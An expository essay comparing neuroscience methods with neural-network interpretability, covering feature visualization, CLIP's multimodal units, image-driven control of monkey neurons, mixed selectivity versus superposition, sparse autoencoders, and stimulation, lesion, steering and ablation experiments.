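A single optimised image can still suggest the wrong description. For one unit, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert obtained an image with eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Other units produced several unrelated kinds of image.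 *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, criticised earlier techniques for assuming that each unit detects only one type of feature.

Researchers also adjust the procedure itself. Explainable Intelligent Systems' essay *Feature Visualization* points out that they usually do this as they go, judging the settings by looking at the images. A method refined this way will tend to produce pictures that people find meaningful, even when the unit's normal behaviour is harder to describe.

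Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 how far the two can diverge. They built networks whose visualizations show arbitrary patterns that have nothing to do with how the networks handle natural images. An invented unit shows why this is possible:

$a(x) = f(x) + g(x)$

Suppose that $f$ detects dogs and reaches at most 10, while $g$ is zero for every photograph but reaches 100 for one abstract pattern. Dataset examples would correctly show dogs. If optimisation found the pattern, it would show only the pattern, because 100 is more than 10. The resulting image would correctly show what activates the unit most, but not how the unit responds to photographs.

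Geirhos and colleagues also reported that ordinary networks, which nobody designs to deceive in this way, process visualizations very differently from natural images. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a visualization can show compelling structure but be only weakly connected to the computation it is meant to explain. Labelling a unit from an optimised image alone is therefore risky. The fur detector is a more convincing case because the researchers used the image to form a hypothesis and then checked it against real photographs.

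Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, introduce feature visualization by comparing it to neuroscientists' search for preferred stimuli, the stimuli that make a cell fire most. Neuroscientists asked the question first, but the optimisation used in feature visualization is a different procedure, and a comparison in a later survey doesn't establish that its inventors got the idea from neuroscience.

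### Units that respond to pictures and words

The closest artificial counterpart of the Halle Berry neuron came from CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a Spider-Man unit near the end of the network. It responds to photographs of people in the costume and of spiders, to comics and drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". They contrast it with a unit in the older network InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. They did not find an exact Jennifer Aniston unit, but they found one for *Friends* that responds to her.

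According to the paper's credits, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man unit while looking through dataset examples, and Nick Cammarata connected it to neurons in the brain, a comparison that frames the whole article. The 2005 study is the first entry in the paper's references. Neuroscience therefore influenced how the researchers interpreted the unit, but they found it with a method that was already standard for networks.

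The experiments on the patients and on CLIP support similar claims about invariance, because in both the stimuli look so different from one another that a simple visual feature can't explain the response. The researchers studying CLIP could test far more stimuli. Chelsea Voss examined how units respond to images of dictionary words, and Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to find out what a unit responds to at different levels of activation. He found that the content of the images sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activation. A description based only on the top examples or on an optimised image would miss this change.

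A response to a written name may also mean something different in the two systems. The patient who read "Halle Berry" presumably knew she was looking at text and not a person. CLIP uses text in an image to help classify it, and Goh and colleagues confirmed that this makes it vulnerable to typographical attacks, in which misleading writing in the picture changes the classification. Responding to both a thing and its name makes a unit look like a concept, but the system it belongs to can still mistake the name for the thing.

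### Images designed for chosen neurons

Neuroscientists cannot calculate a neuron's derivatives, so they use those of a network that predicts the neuron's responses. They first record responses to ordinary images and fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each recording site. They then use this fitted model to optimise an image, which they show to the animal.

Bashivan and colleagues did this in V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual system. They report pushing the activity of a chosen site beyond the levels that natural images produce. They also attempted the harder task of controlling a whole population, so that one site became active without its neighbours. They describe their control of the population as unprecedented, though not yet perfect.

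More recent experiments from the same laboratory attempt this in IT cortex, the area that Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues compared between monkeys and humans. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) started with natural photographs and searched for small changes to the pixels, rather than creating images from scratch. On the first day, they typically recorded from ten sites, each of which pooled the spikes of several neurons. Overnight, they fitted the network and designed changes to a new set of photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and changed photographs. The main results come from six such experiments in three monkeys.

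To measure precision, they split the change in activity into an intended part and a side effect. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes at all the sites and $\hat{u}$ is the chosen direction, with a length of 1, then

$\text{intended} = \Delta \cdot \hat{u}, \qquad \text{side effect} = \Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$

Suppose we want to raise activity at only the first of three sites, so $\hat{u} = (1, 0, 0)$, and the activity changes by (3, 0.5, −0.5). The intended effect is 3, and the side effect is (0, 0.5, −0.5).

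In one experiment, the researchers targeted three of seven sites in turn, using 50 photographs:

| Target | Range for original photographs (spikes per second) | Average for altered photographs (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| Site 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| Site 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

The first site's average response was about 75% higher than its strongest response to any original photograph. The third site's average response also rose a great deal but stayed within the natural range. Responses at sites that were not the target usually changed little.

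Gaziv and colleagues also targeted patterns across several sites at once. They measured effects in σ, a standardised unit based on the sites' normal range of responses. Across four experiments with ten target patterns each, the intended effect was typically 2.7σ. This was about two and a half times the side effect on a single image, and nearly five times the side effect that remained after averaging over images. They also used eleven patterns over six sites to draw a recognisable MIT logo, column by column, in the monkey's neural activity.

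The network usually predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the brain produced, but its predictions of which patterns would be easier to achieve were largely correct. The network also predicted that no fixed change would work on every photograph, so the researchers designed a separate change for each image and target. They concentrated on increasing activity because preliminary work suggested that reducing it was harder.

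These results are strong evidence that the network predicts the neurons' responses well, even for images outside the set used for fitting. They are less helpful for describing in words what a site responds to. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, yet the first site's response went far beyond its natural range. As with the noisy images in feature visualization, a person can inspect the most effective stimuli and may still not see what makes them effective.

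A network can also predict accurately without working as the brain does. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) took a leading model of the mouse visual system, trained to predict neurons' responses to natural videos, and examined it as a physiologist would. They showed it 88 sequences of moving gratings and flow patterns, in eight directions, and recorded the tuning of its internal units.

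The model's outputs agreed with the biological data in their selectivity for orientation and direction. But its early layers contained groups of units that stayed active throughout a trial without preferring any direction or type of stimulus. Bertram and colleagues found no such separate group in the mouse's retina or visual cortex. A middle stage with feedback connections was more similar to the brain, but the stage after it achieved its accuracy with many specialised sets of units that they consider biologically implausible. This was a different model from the ones used with monkeys, so the findings don't refute those results, but they do show that a model can match a neuron's tuning while producing it in a different way.

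### Strong tuning and importance

Suppose an experimenter has tested enough stimuli to be sure that a unit responds to cats and little else. The unit may still contribute almost nothing to recognising cats. A common measure of selectivity compares the unit's average activation for its best class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$\text{selectivity} = \dfrac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$

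It is 1 for a unit that responds to one class only and 0 for a unit that responds equally to its best class and to the rest. Two invented units that send their activation to a cat output show what it leaves out:

| Unit | Cats | Other classes | Selectivity | Outgoing weight | Difference at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

Someone searching for a cat detector would choose unit A, but unit B contributes 25 times as much to separating cats from everything else. Selectivity describes what activates a unit, but the unit's importance also depends on how the rest of the network uses that activation.

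In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues investigated this in trained networks. Hu and colleagues cite that study and a 2026 paper by Dipani and Ratan Murty for the finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for the task. Selective units can still matter, however. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues changed a network's behaviour by manipulating units with a recognisable meaning.

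The neurons that responded to Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry raise the same problem. They are among the most selective cells recorded in a human brain, yet people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore suggested that these cells help turn what a person sees into long-term memories, not that they are needed for seeing a face.

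## Units that respond to many things

Cells as selective as the Jennifer Aniston neuron are unusual. In the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and short-term memory, a neuron may fire more for one object than for another, but only during one particular task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features.

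*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats "mixed selectivity" as the usual neuroscientific name for polysemanticity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls the two concepts similar and then discusses interpretability researchers' explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The two terms describe similar observations, but the benefit neuroscientists attribute to mixed selectivity is almost the opposite of the benefit of superposition.

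### Prefrontal neurons in a memory task

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings of neurons in monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The monkeys saw the objects one at a time, with a delay after each. They then either judged whether a new sequence matched the first or looked at the original objects in the order they had appeared. The neurons' responses depended on the first object, the second object and the type of task, in mixtures that looked disorderly and differed from neuron to neuron.

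To test whether these mixtures carried usable information, Rigotti and colleagues removed each neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task, so that its average response no longer revealed that aspect. They could still decode the aspect from the population. The analysis kept the neurons and removed only their individual selectivity, although Hu and colleagues describe it as excluding the selective neurons.

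It may seem impossible to decode something for which no neuron is selective. Let $a$ stand for the task and $b$ for the object, each with the value 0 or 1. One neuron responds to the object, and another fires when exactly one of the two variables is 1:

| Task $a$ | Object $b$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron's average response is 0.5 in both tasks, so neither is selective for the task by itself. But each of the four rows has a different pair of responses, so the two responses together determine the task. A weighted sum of the two responses isn't enough to distinguish the tasks, because its average is also the same in both. The decoder needs a nonlinear step, such as first identifying the row.

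### Why the mixing has to be nonlinear

Rigotti and colleagues were mainly interested in what a downstream neuron could do with such responses. Suppose that an animal should act when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR), and that the downstream neuron can only compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. If one neuron responds to $a$ and another to $b$, the score is

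$s(a,b) = w_a a + w_b b + c$

and, whatever the weights,

$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$

because both sides equal $w_a + w_b + 2c$. The rule requires both scores on the left to be positive and both scores on the right to be negative, which is impossible. A neuron that responds to $3a + 2b$ doesn't help, even though it has mixed selectivity, because its response is already a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$.

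A neuron that responds to the product $ab$, and so fires only when both variables are 1, makes the problem easy:

$\text{XOR} = a + b - 2ab$

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a + b - 2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A simple cell can compute the product. If it adds its inputs and fires at $a + b - 1$ when this is positive, and stays silent otherwise, its response equals $ab$ in all four rows.

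The neurons for $a$ and $b$ place the four conditions at the corners of a square, and the product neuron lifts one corner out of the square's plane. This raises the dimensionality of the representation, the number of coordinates needed to specify all its points, from two to three. A linear readout can divide the corners of the square into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways, all except XOR and its reverse. With the third dimension, it can produce all 16 divisions. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, which discusses the monkey study, explains that the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with dimensionality.

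The representations in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex had high dimensionality when the animals responded correctly. On error trials the dimensionality collapsed, although the identity of the objects could still be decoded. The mistakes therefore coincided with a loss of the combinations, not of the individual facts. This links dimensionality to behaviour more closely than decoding accuracy alone would, but it is still a correlation. A lapse of attention, for instance, might separately reduce the dimensionality and cause the error.

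Later studies support the emphasis on nonlinear mixing. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that physiologists have found little purely linear mixing, and that it would not bring the same advantages as nonlinear mixing. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found nonlinearly mixed neurons more often in the prefrontal than the parietal cortex of macaques doing a working-memory task. Nonlinear mixing may also have a benefit unrelated to flexible readout. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, show that it can help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably.

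### Three features in two dimensions

A language model may have to represent a huge number of people, places and topics, most of which are absent from any given sentence. If each of these features had its own direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 1,000 units could represent only 1,000 of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to exceed this limit by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

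Take three features and two units. The features have values $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, which are never negative, and their directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The layer's activation pattern is the weighted sum

$h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$

To read a feature, the decoder takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. Two different directions have a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two. The decoder then replaces negative readings with zero, an operation called ReLU:

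| Active features (value 1 each) | Three readings | After negative values are cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the decoder recovers all three values exactly. With two, it outputs 0.5 for each active feature instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, so no decoder could distinguish this case from one in which none is active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point this out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, which works through the same arrangement.

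Representing a third feature in the layer causes errors when features are active together, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. Errors are rare if each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, because two or more are then active on only about 0.7% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not filter out the interference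 between features.

The need for filtering also affects how to interpret a failed probe. Shi and colleagues consider two features represented in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, with each feature either 0 or 1. A decoder with a ReLU makes errors only when both features are active, but the best linear decoder explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rarely they are active together. A linear probe may therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer could easily decode.

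### Compression and expansion

The two units in the example are polysemantic. If $w_1$ points along the first unit, the units' activations are

$h_1 = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.87\,(f_2 - f_3)$

When a network uses superposition to represent three features with two neurons, a physiologist recording those neurons would find that each responds to more than one feature. But each neuron's response is a weighted sum of the features, and this linear mixing does not help a downstream neuron compute XOR. Superposition fits three features into two dimensions, whereas adding a neuron that responds to the product of two variables spreads those variables over three. The overlap in superposition saves room but creates noise that the network has to filter out. In the account by Rigotti and colleagues, the nonlinear mixture is useful in itself because it gives the downstream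 neuron a combination it could not compute with a weighted sum.

Superposition and nonlinear mixing can occur together. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. When the features were rare enough, the networks used superposition, so their units took part in a nonlinear computation while also sharing features. The two would be hard to separate in recordings from a brain. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so even one that only adds up overlapping inputs will look nonlinear near its threshold. Evidence of nonlinear mixing therefore doesn't rule out superposition among the inputs.

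Polysemanticity does not prove superposition either. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, although the features don't overlap and a decoder can separate them perfectly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes this distinction but still interprets its own results as evidence of superposition in the early layers of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more cautious and treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis not yet established. Elhage and colleagues knew the features in their small networks because they had made them up, whereas researchers studying a language model first have to find its features.

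### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists developed a method for this kind of search in the 1990s. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, asked why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly to the narrow oriented strips that Hubel and Wiesel had found. They represented small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns, using only a few patterns for each patch. The learned patterns were localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of those neurons. The experiment used no neural recordings and showed that a sparse description of natural images is enough to produce such patterns.

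Let $x$ be the patch, $d_i$ the learned patterns and $a_i$ the amount of each pattern in the patch. Sparse coding minimises

$\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One of the penalties Olshausen and Field considered was the absolute value, $S(a_i) = |a_i|$.

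The original sparse autoencoder (SAE) minimises the same expression with that penalty, except that it adds a constant to the reconstruction. Here $x$ is a network's activation pattern instead of a patch of a photograph, and each $d_i$ is a direction that may correspond to a feature. Researchers call the learned dimensions latents, and $a_i$ is the value of the $i$th latent. There are usually many times more latents than units, but only a few latents are active for any one input.

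The two methods differ mainly in how they find the amounts $a_i$. Sparse coding searches for the best amounts separately for each input. An SAE has an encoder that computes them in a single step, usually a weighted sum followed by a ReLU or a similar cut-off. This is much faster, which matters when there are billions of activation patterns to analyse, but it can be less accurate. In the example of the three arrows, when features 1 and 2 are active, the single step gives 0.5 for each, although the correct value is 1. Sparse coding can subtract the part of $h$ that these amounts explain, compute amounts for what remains and add them to the first ones. Repeating this raises the two amounts to 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, while the third stays at zero. No other weights or threshold would make the single step correct in every case with one or two active features.

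The documents give clearer evidence of descent from neuroscience here than they did for probing. Elhage and colleagues cite Olshausen's 1997 work for the idea that features of the natural world are sparse. They describe finding the directions in a network with superposition as a relatively standard "sparse coding" problem, though on a massive scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an archived copy of a 2024 study, reports that *Toy Models of Superposition* then triggered efforts to apply dictionary learning, the general name for methods that learn such directions. Shi and colleagues cite the 1996 paper itself. But neuroscience was not the only source. Elhage and colleagues also credit compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and researchers in natural language processing had applied dictionary learning to language models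 before SAEs became popular.

### What sparse autoencoders have delivered

An early paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describes a latent in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, like the cells that responded both to photographs of the Sydney Opera House and to its name. When the researchers held this latent at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many SAE latents are substantially more specific than single units, and some influence behaviour.

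An appealing example doesn't show that SAEs are better than simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs against simpler tools by training probes on 113 datasets. Each probe had to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline came from a front page. The researchers ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and passed its activations through an SAE. They then fitted a linear classifier to the latents that differed most between the two answers, using at most 128 of them, and compared it with five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

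To make the comparison realistic, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with deliberately wrong labels, even though they should have a better chance when data is poor, since a probe built from meaningful parts has less to learn. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets.

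One latent seemed to stand for "living room". It scored 0.99 at identifying English texts that contained the phrase, where guessing would score 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had labelled it from English examples would have given it too broad a meaning, as can happen with a neuron tested on too few pictures.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report of a small advantage for SAE probes that used latents from every position in a text. With a similar method, SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets against baselines that used only the last position. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines also used the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from restricting the baselines to the last position.

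SAEs did help the researchers find labelling errors in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent's activations did not match many of the labels, and when the researchers checked, many of the labels were wrong. An ordinary linear classifier revealed the same problem, although the latent was better at classifying the mislabelled sentences.

These results are good evidence against routinely replacing ordinary probes with current SAEs, but weaker evidence about whether the latents match the network's own features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of features might give a linear classifier little extra help, because the classifier can already use any direction in the activations. They present their study as one data point, not a refutation of SAEs.

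Work from 2026 bears more directly on whether the latents are real. Shi and colleagues report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations therefore can't show that training discovered the network's features. Other researchers have obtained interpretable-looking latents even from networks with random weights. Hu and colleagues write that an SAE's decomposition is not unique. They cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual latents changed between training runs, while the larger subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

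The objective is one reason an SAE may learn latents that don't match the network's features. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "large" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with a value of 1. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct the pattern perfectly at a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent for "large animal", pointing halfway between them, also reconstructs it perfectly, but at a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If large animals are common and the SAE has latents to spare, the penalty favours the combined latent, even though the network has no separate feature for large animals. Sparsity is a reasonable guess about how a network organises its features, but the SAE will impose it even if that guess is wrong.

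### Dictionary methods for neural recordings

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that neuroscientists could benefit from SAEs. Some were already working with Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning (DUNL), a closely related method for separating the overlapping influences on a neuron's activity. Ba (2025) describes DUNL in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute.

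An SAE for a language model breaks up the pattern across many units at one moment. DUNL can break up the activity of a single neuron over time, on a single trial. It assumes that each event, such as a puff of odour or a reward, sets off a response of a characteristic shape, called a kernel. The neuron's expected activity at time $t$ is then the sum

$r(t) = \text{baseline} + \sum_k \sum_i a_{k,i}\, h_k(t - t_i)$

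where $h_k$ is the $k$-th kernel, $t_i$ is the time of an event and $a_{k,i}$ is the strength of that response to it. For example, take a kernel of 3, 2, 1 over three time steps. An event of strength 2 at the first step contributes 6, 4, 2. An event of strength 1 at the third step contributes 3, 2, 1 from there on. Without a baseline, the neuron's expected activity is 6, 4, 5, 2, 1. DUNL has to work backwards from a noisy version of this sequence to the kernel and the strengths, and the assumption that events are sparse makes the problem manageable.

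*Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* applied DUNL to neurons in the olfactory cortex. The researchers gave DUNL the times of the odour pulses, and it learned one kernel for each neuron and a strength for each response. Its encoder repeated the same correction step 100 times, using a ReLU to set negative strengths to zero. This procedure also moved the readings of the two overlapping features from 0.5 towards 1, but here it is built into a network with a fixed number of layers. DUNL is therefore intermediate between classical sparse coding and the SAEs common in interpretability. It also treats spikes as random counts, which is unnecessary in an SAE for noiseless activations.

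Ba's main example is dopamine neurons, which respond to both a stimulus's salience (how noticeable it is) and its value. Averaging over trials blurs the two responses, but DUNL separated them into different components. Ba uses a term from interpretability, saying that such neurons encode several concepts "in superposition". The term suits DUNL, which assumes that a neuron's activity is the sum of these contributions. If a neuron responds to the product of two variables, splitting its activity into a part for each would discard the combination that Rigotti and colleagues found valuable.

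Ba also says that SAEs became popular for language models "subsequent to our work". The DUNL paper appeared in *Neuron* in March 2025, well after the SAE papers of 2023, so any claim that the group came first has to rest on its earlier research. Whichever came first, DUNL looks more like another branch of the tradition that includes sparse coding than a method borrowed from interpretability.

People still have to label DUNL's components, as they do an SAE's latents, and Ba asks whether such components are the true ones. For dopamine neurons, an experimenter can at least vary the size of a reward and check whether the supposed value component changes with it. Researchers can vary a language model's input in the same way, but for most SAE latents they have no variable chosen in advance to check against.

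## Lesions and stimulation, ablation and patching

Varying a reward tests a label by changing the input. Researchers can test the label more directly by changing the component itself and observing what happens to the behaviour. Neuroscientists do this by stimulating or silencing tissue, and interpretability researchers do it by adding to activations, removing them or replacing them. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply one idea of causation to both, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. Researchers can almost never hold every other variable fixed in a brain, but they can do so exactly in a network.

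### Stimulation and steering

In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome reported that a weak electric current in area MT (also called V5) could change how monkeys judged motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment. A monkey watched a display in which some dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest jumped randomly. The dots then vanished, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. It got a drink for correct answers.

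MT suited the experiment because neurons with the same preferred direction sit together in columns. The researchers looked for sites where the preference stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres and matched the display to the neurons there. On a random half of the trials, they passed a current of 10 microamperes through the electrode while the dots were visible. Earlier measurements suggested that this current would directly activate cells up to about 85 micrometres away.

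They then compared how often the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction with and without the current. A curve of this form describes the choices:

$P(\text{preferred}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c+s)}}$

Here $c$ is the percentage of dots that move together, negative when they move in the non-preferred direction, $k$ is the monkey's sensitivity, and $s$ is the shift caused by the current. In one experiment $s$ was 7.7, so the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction. In another it was 20.1. If $k$ were 0.1, a monkey looking at purely random dots would choose the preferred direction 50% of the time without the current, 68% of the time with the smaller shift and 88% with the larger one.

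The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of the 30 it moved judgements towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. Confusion alone would not explain why the shifts agreed with the neurons' tuning. Stimulation produced opposite biases at two sites that had opposite preferences and were only 250 micrometres apart. It had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later let the monkey answer whenever it was ready, and found that stimulation sped up decisions for the preferred direction and slowed those for the opposite one.

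The same laboratory had also damaged MT. After a small lesion, the monkey needed three to eight times as many coherent dots to judge motion in the affected half of the visual field. Its judgements of motion in the other half, and of stationary stripes, were as good as before. Newsome and colleagues point out that this left open an extreme interpretation, that MT supplies only a non-specific drive to some other area that holds the direction signals. The stimulation results are hard to reconcile with that interpretation, because the effect depended on which direction the stimulated cells preferred.

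Steering is the corresponding experiment on a language model. The researcher runs two sets of prompts that differ in one property, such as polite and rude requests, and saves the activations of one layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $v$. While the model writes new text, the researcher replaces the layer's activation pattern $h$ with

$h' = h + \alpha v$

and lets the later layers run as usual. Larger values of $\alpha$ correspond to a stronger current, and a random direction of the same length serves as a control. The experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge latent worked in this way too, with a direction from an SAE.

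Both experiments support the claim that pushing a representation moves behaviour in the way its tuning predicts. Steering doesn't need columns of similarly tuned neurons, since $v$ can involve any combination of units. An electrode in prefrontal cortex, where neighbouring neurons may have quite different mixtures of preferences, would have no group of similarly tuned neurons to target. But the monkey experiment has a better scale, because Newsome and colleagues expressed the effect as an equivalent change in the stimulus. A value of $\alpha$ means little by itself and may push activations far beyond anything an ordinary prompt produces. Researchers could calibrate steering by finding how much the prompt would have to change to have the same effect.

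### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested the seemingly natural assumption that a region helps to compute a behaviour if silencing the region ruins it. They used two regions that animals were known not to need for the behaviours studied.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that lose motor cortex after learning this skill still perform it well five to ten days later. Yet when the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, it severely disrupted their timing and paw movements. One of these rats later had its motor cortex removed, and ten days later it performed as well as before.

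Experiments on Nif, a brain region in zebra finches, produced the same contradiction. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song.

| Treatment | Birds | Song |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent lesion of Nif on both sides | 5 | Close to normal when singing resumed two days later |
| Muscimol in Nif on both sides | 5 | Severely degraded, like the babbling of a young bird |
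| Muscimol just above Nif, closer to HVC | 5 | No effect |

The lesioned birds could not have relearned the song, because they had not sung since the operation. To see what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side in birds that already had recording electrodes in HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, spontaneous HVC activity collapsed at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly distorted. By the second day the song was back to normal, and by the third, HVC activity differed from its old pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings. In a computer model, HVC neurons that adjusted their own firing thresholds recovered similarly. As the model also predicted, the birds' songs at first ran slow and broke off early.

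Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish instructive regions, which contribute information or computation that the behaviour needs, from permissive ones, whose activity only keeps other circuits working. Nif is permissive when a bird sings a song it already knows, but it seems to be instructive when a young bird is learning one. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Reardon (2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by the discrepancy. He thinks the brain works on several timescales and that any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

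Permanent lesions are no safer, however. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* explains that an animal may recover because the region was never directly involved or because another region has taken over. The monkeys with small lesions in MT recovered within a week of daily practice, even though MT is involved in motion perception. One monkey that lost all of MT on one side had a permanent deficit.

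Ablation in a network raises a similar problem. The researcher replaces a component's output with a fixed value, lets the rest of the network finish and measures how much performance drops. Amnesic probing is a version that removes a single property. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, list three common sources for the replacement value: another input, the average over many inputs, or zero. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that unit $z$ always has the value 5 and that a later unit computes

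$\text{ReLU}(s + z - 5)$

where $s$ is a signal from elsewhere. Normally the later unit passes $s$ on unchanged. If the researcher sets $z$ to zero, a signal of 2 becomes $\text{ReLU}(-3) = 0$ and disappears, although $z$ carried no information about it. Setting $z$ to its average changes nothing. In the terms of the songbird study, $z$ is permissive, and ablation to zero makes it look instructive.

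A network with fixed weights will not adjust its thresholds overnight the way HVC seems to. To imitate the bird's recovery, a researcher would have to train the network further after the ablation. But a network can compensate for an ablation within a single run, and then the ablation understates the removed component's role rather than overstating it.

### Two causes for one output

Suppose a system produces an output if A or B is active, and both normally are:

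| Condition | A | B | Output = A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
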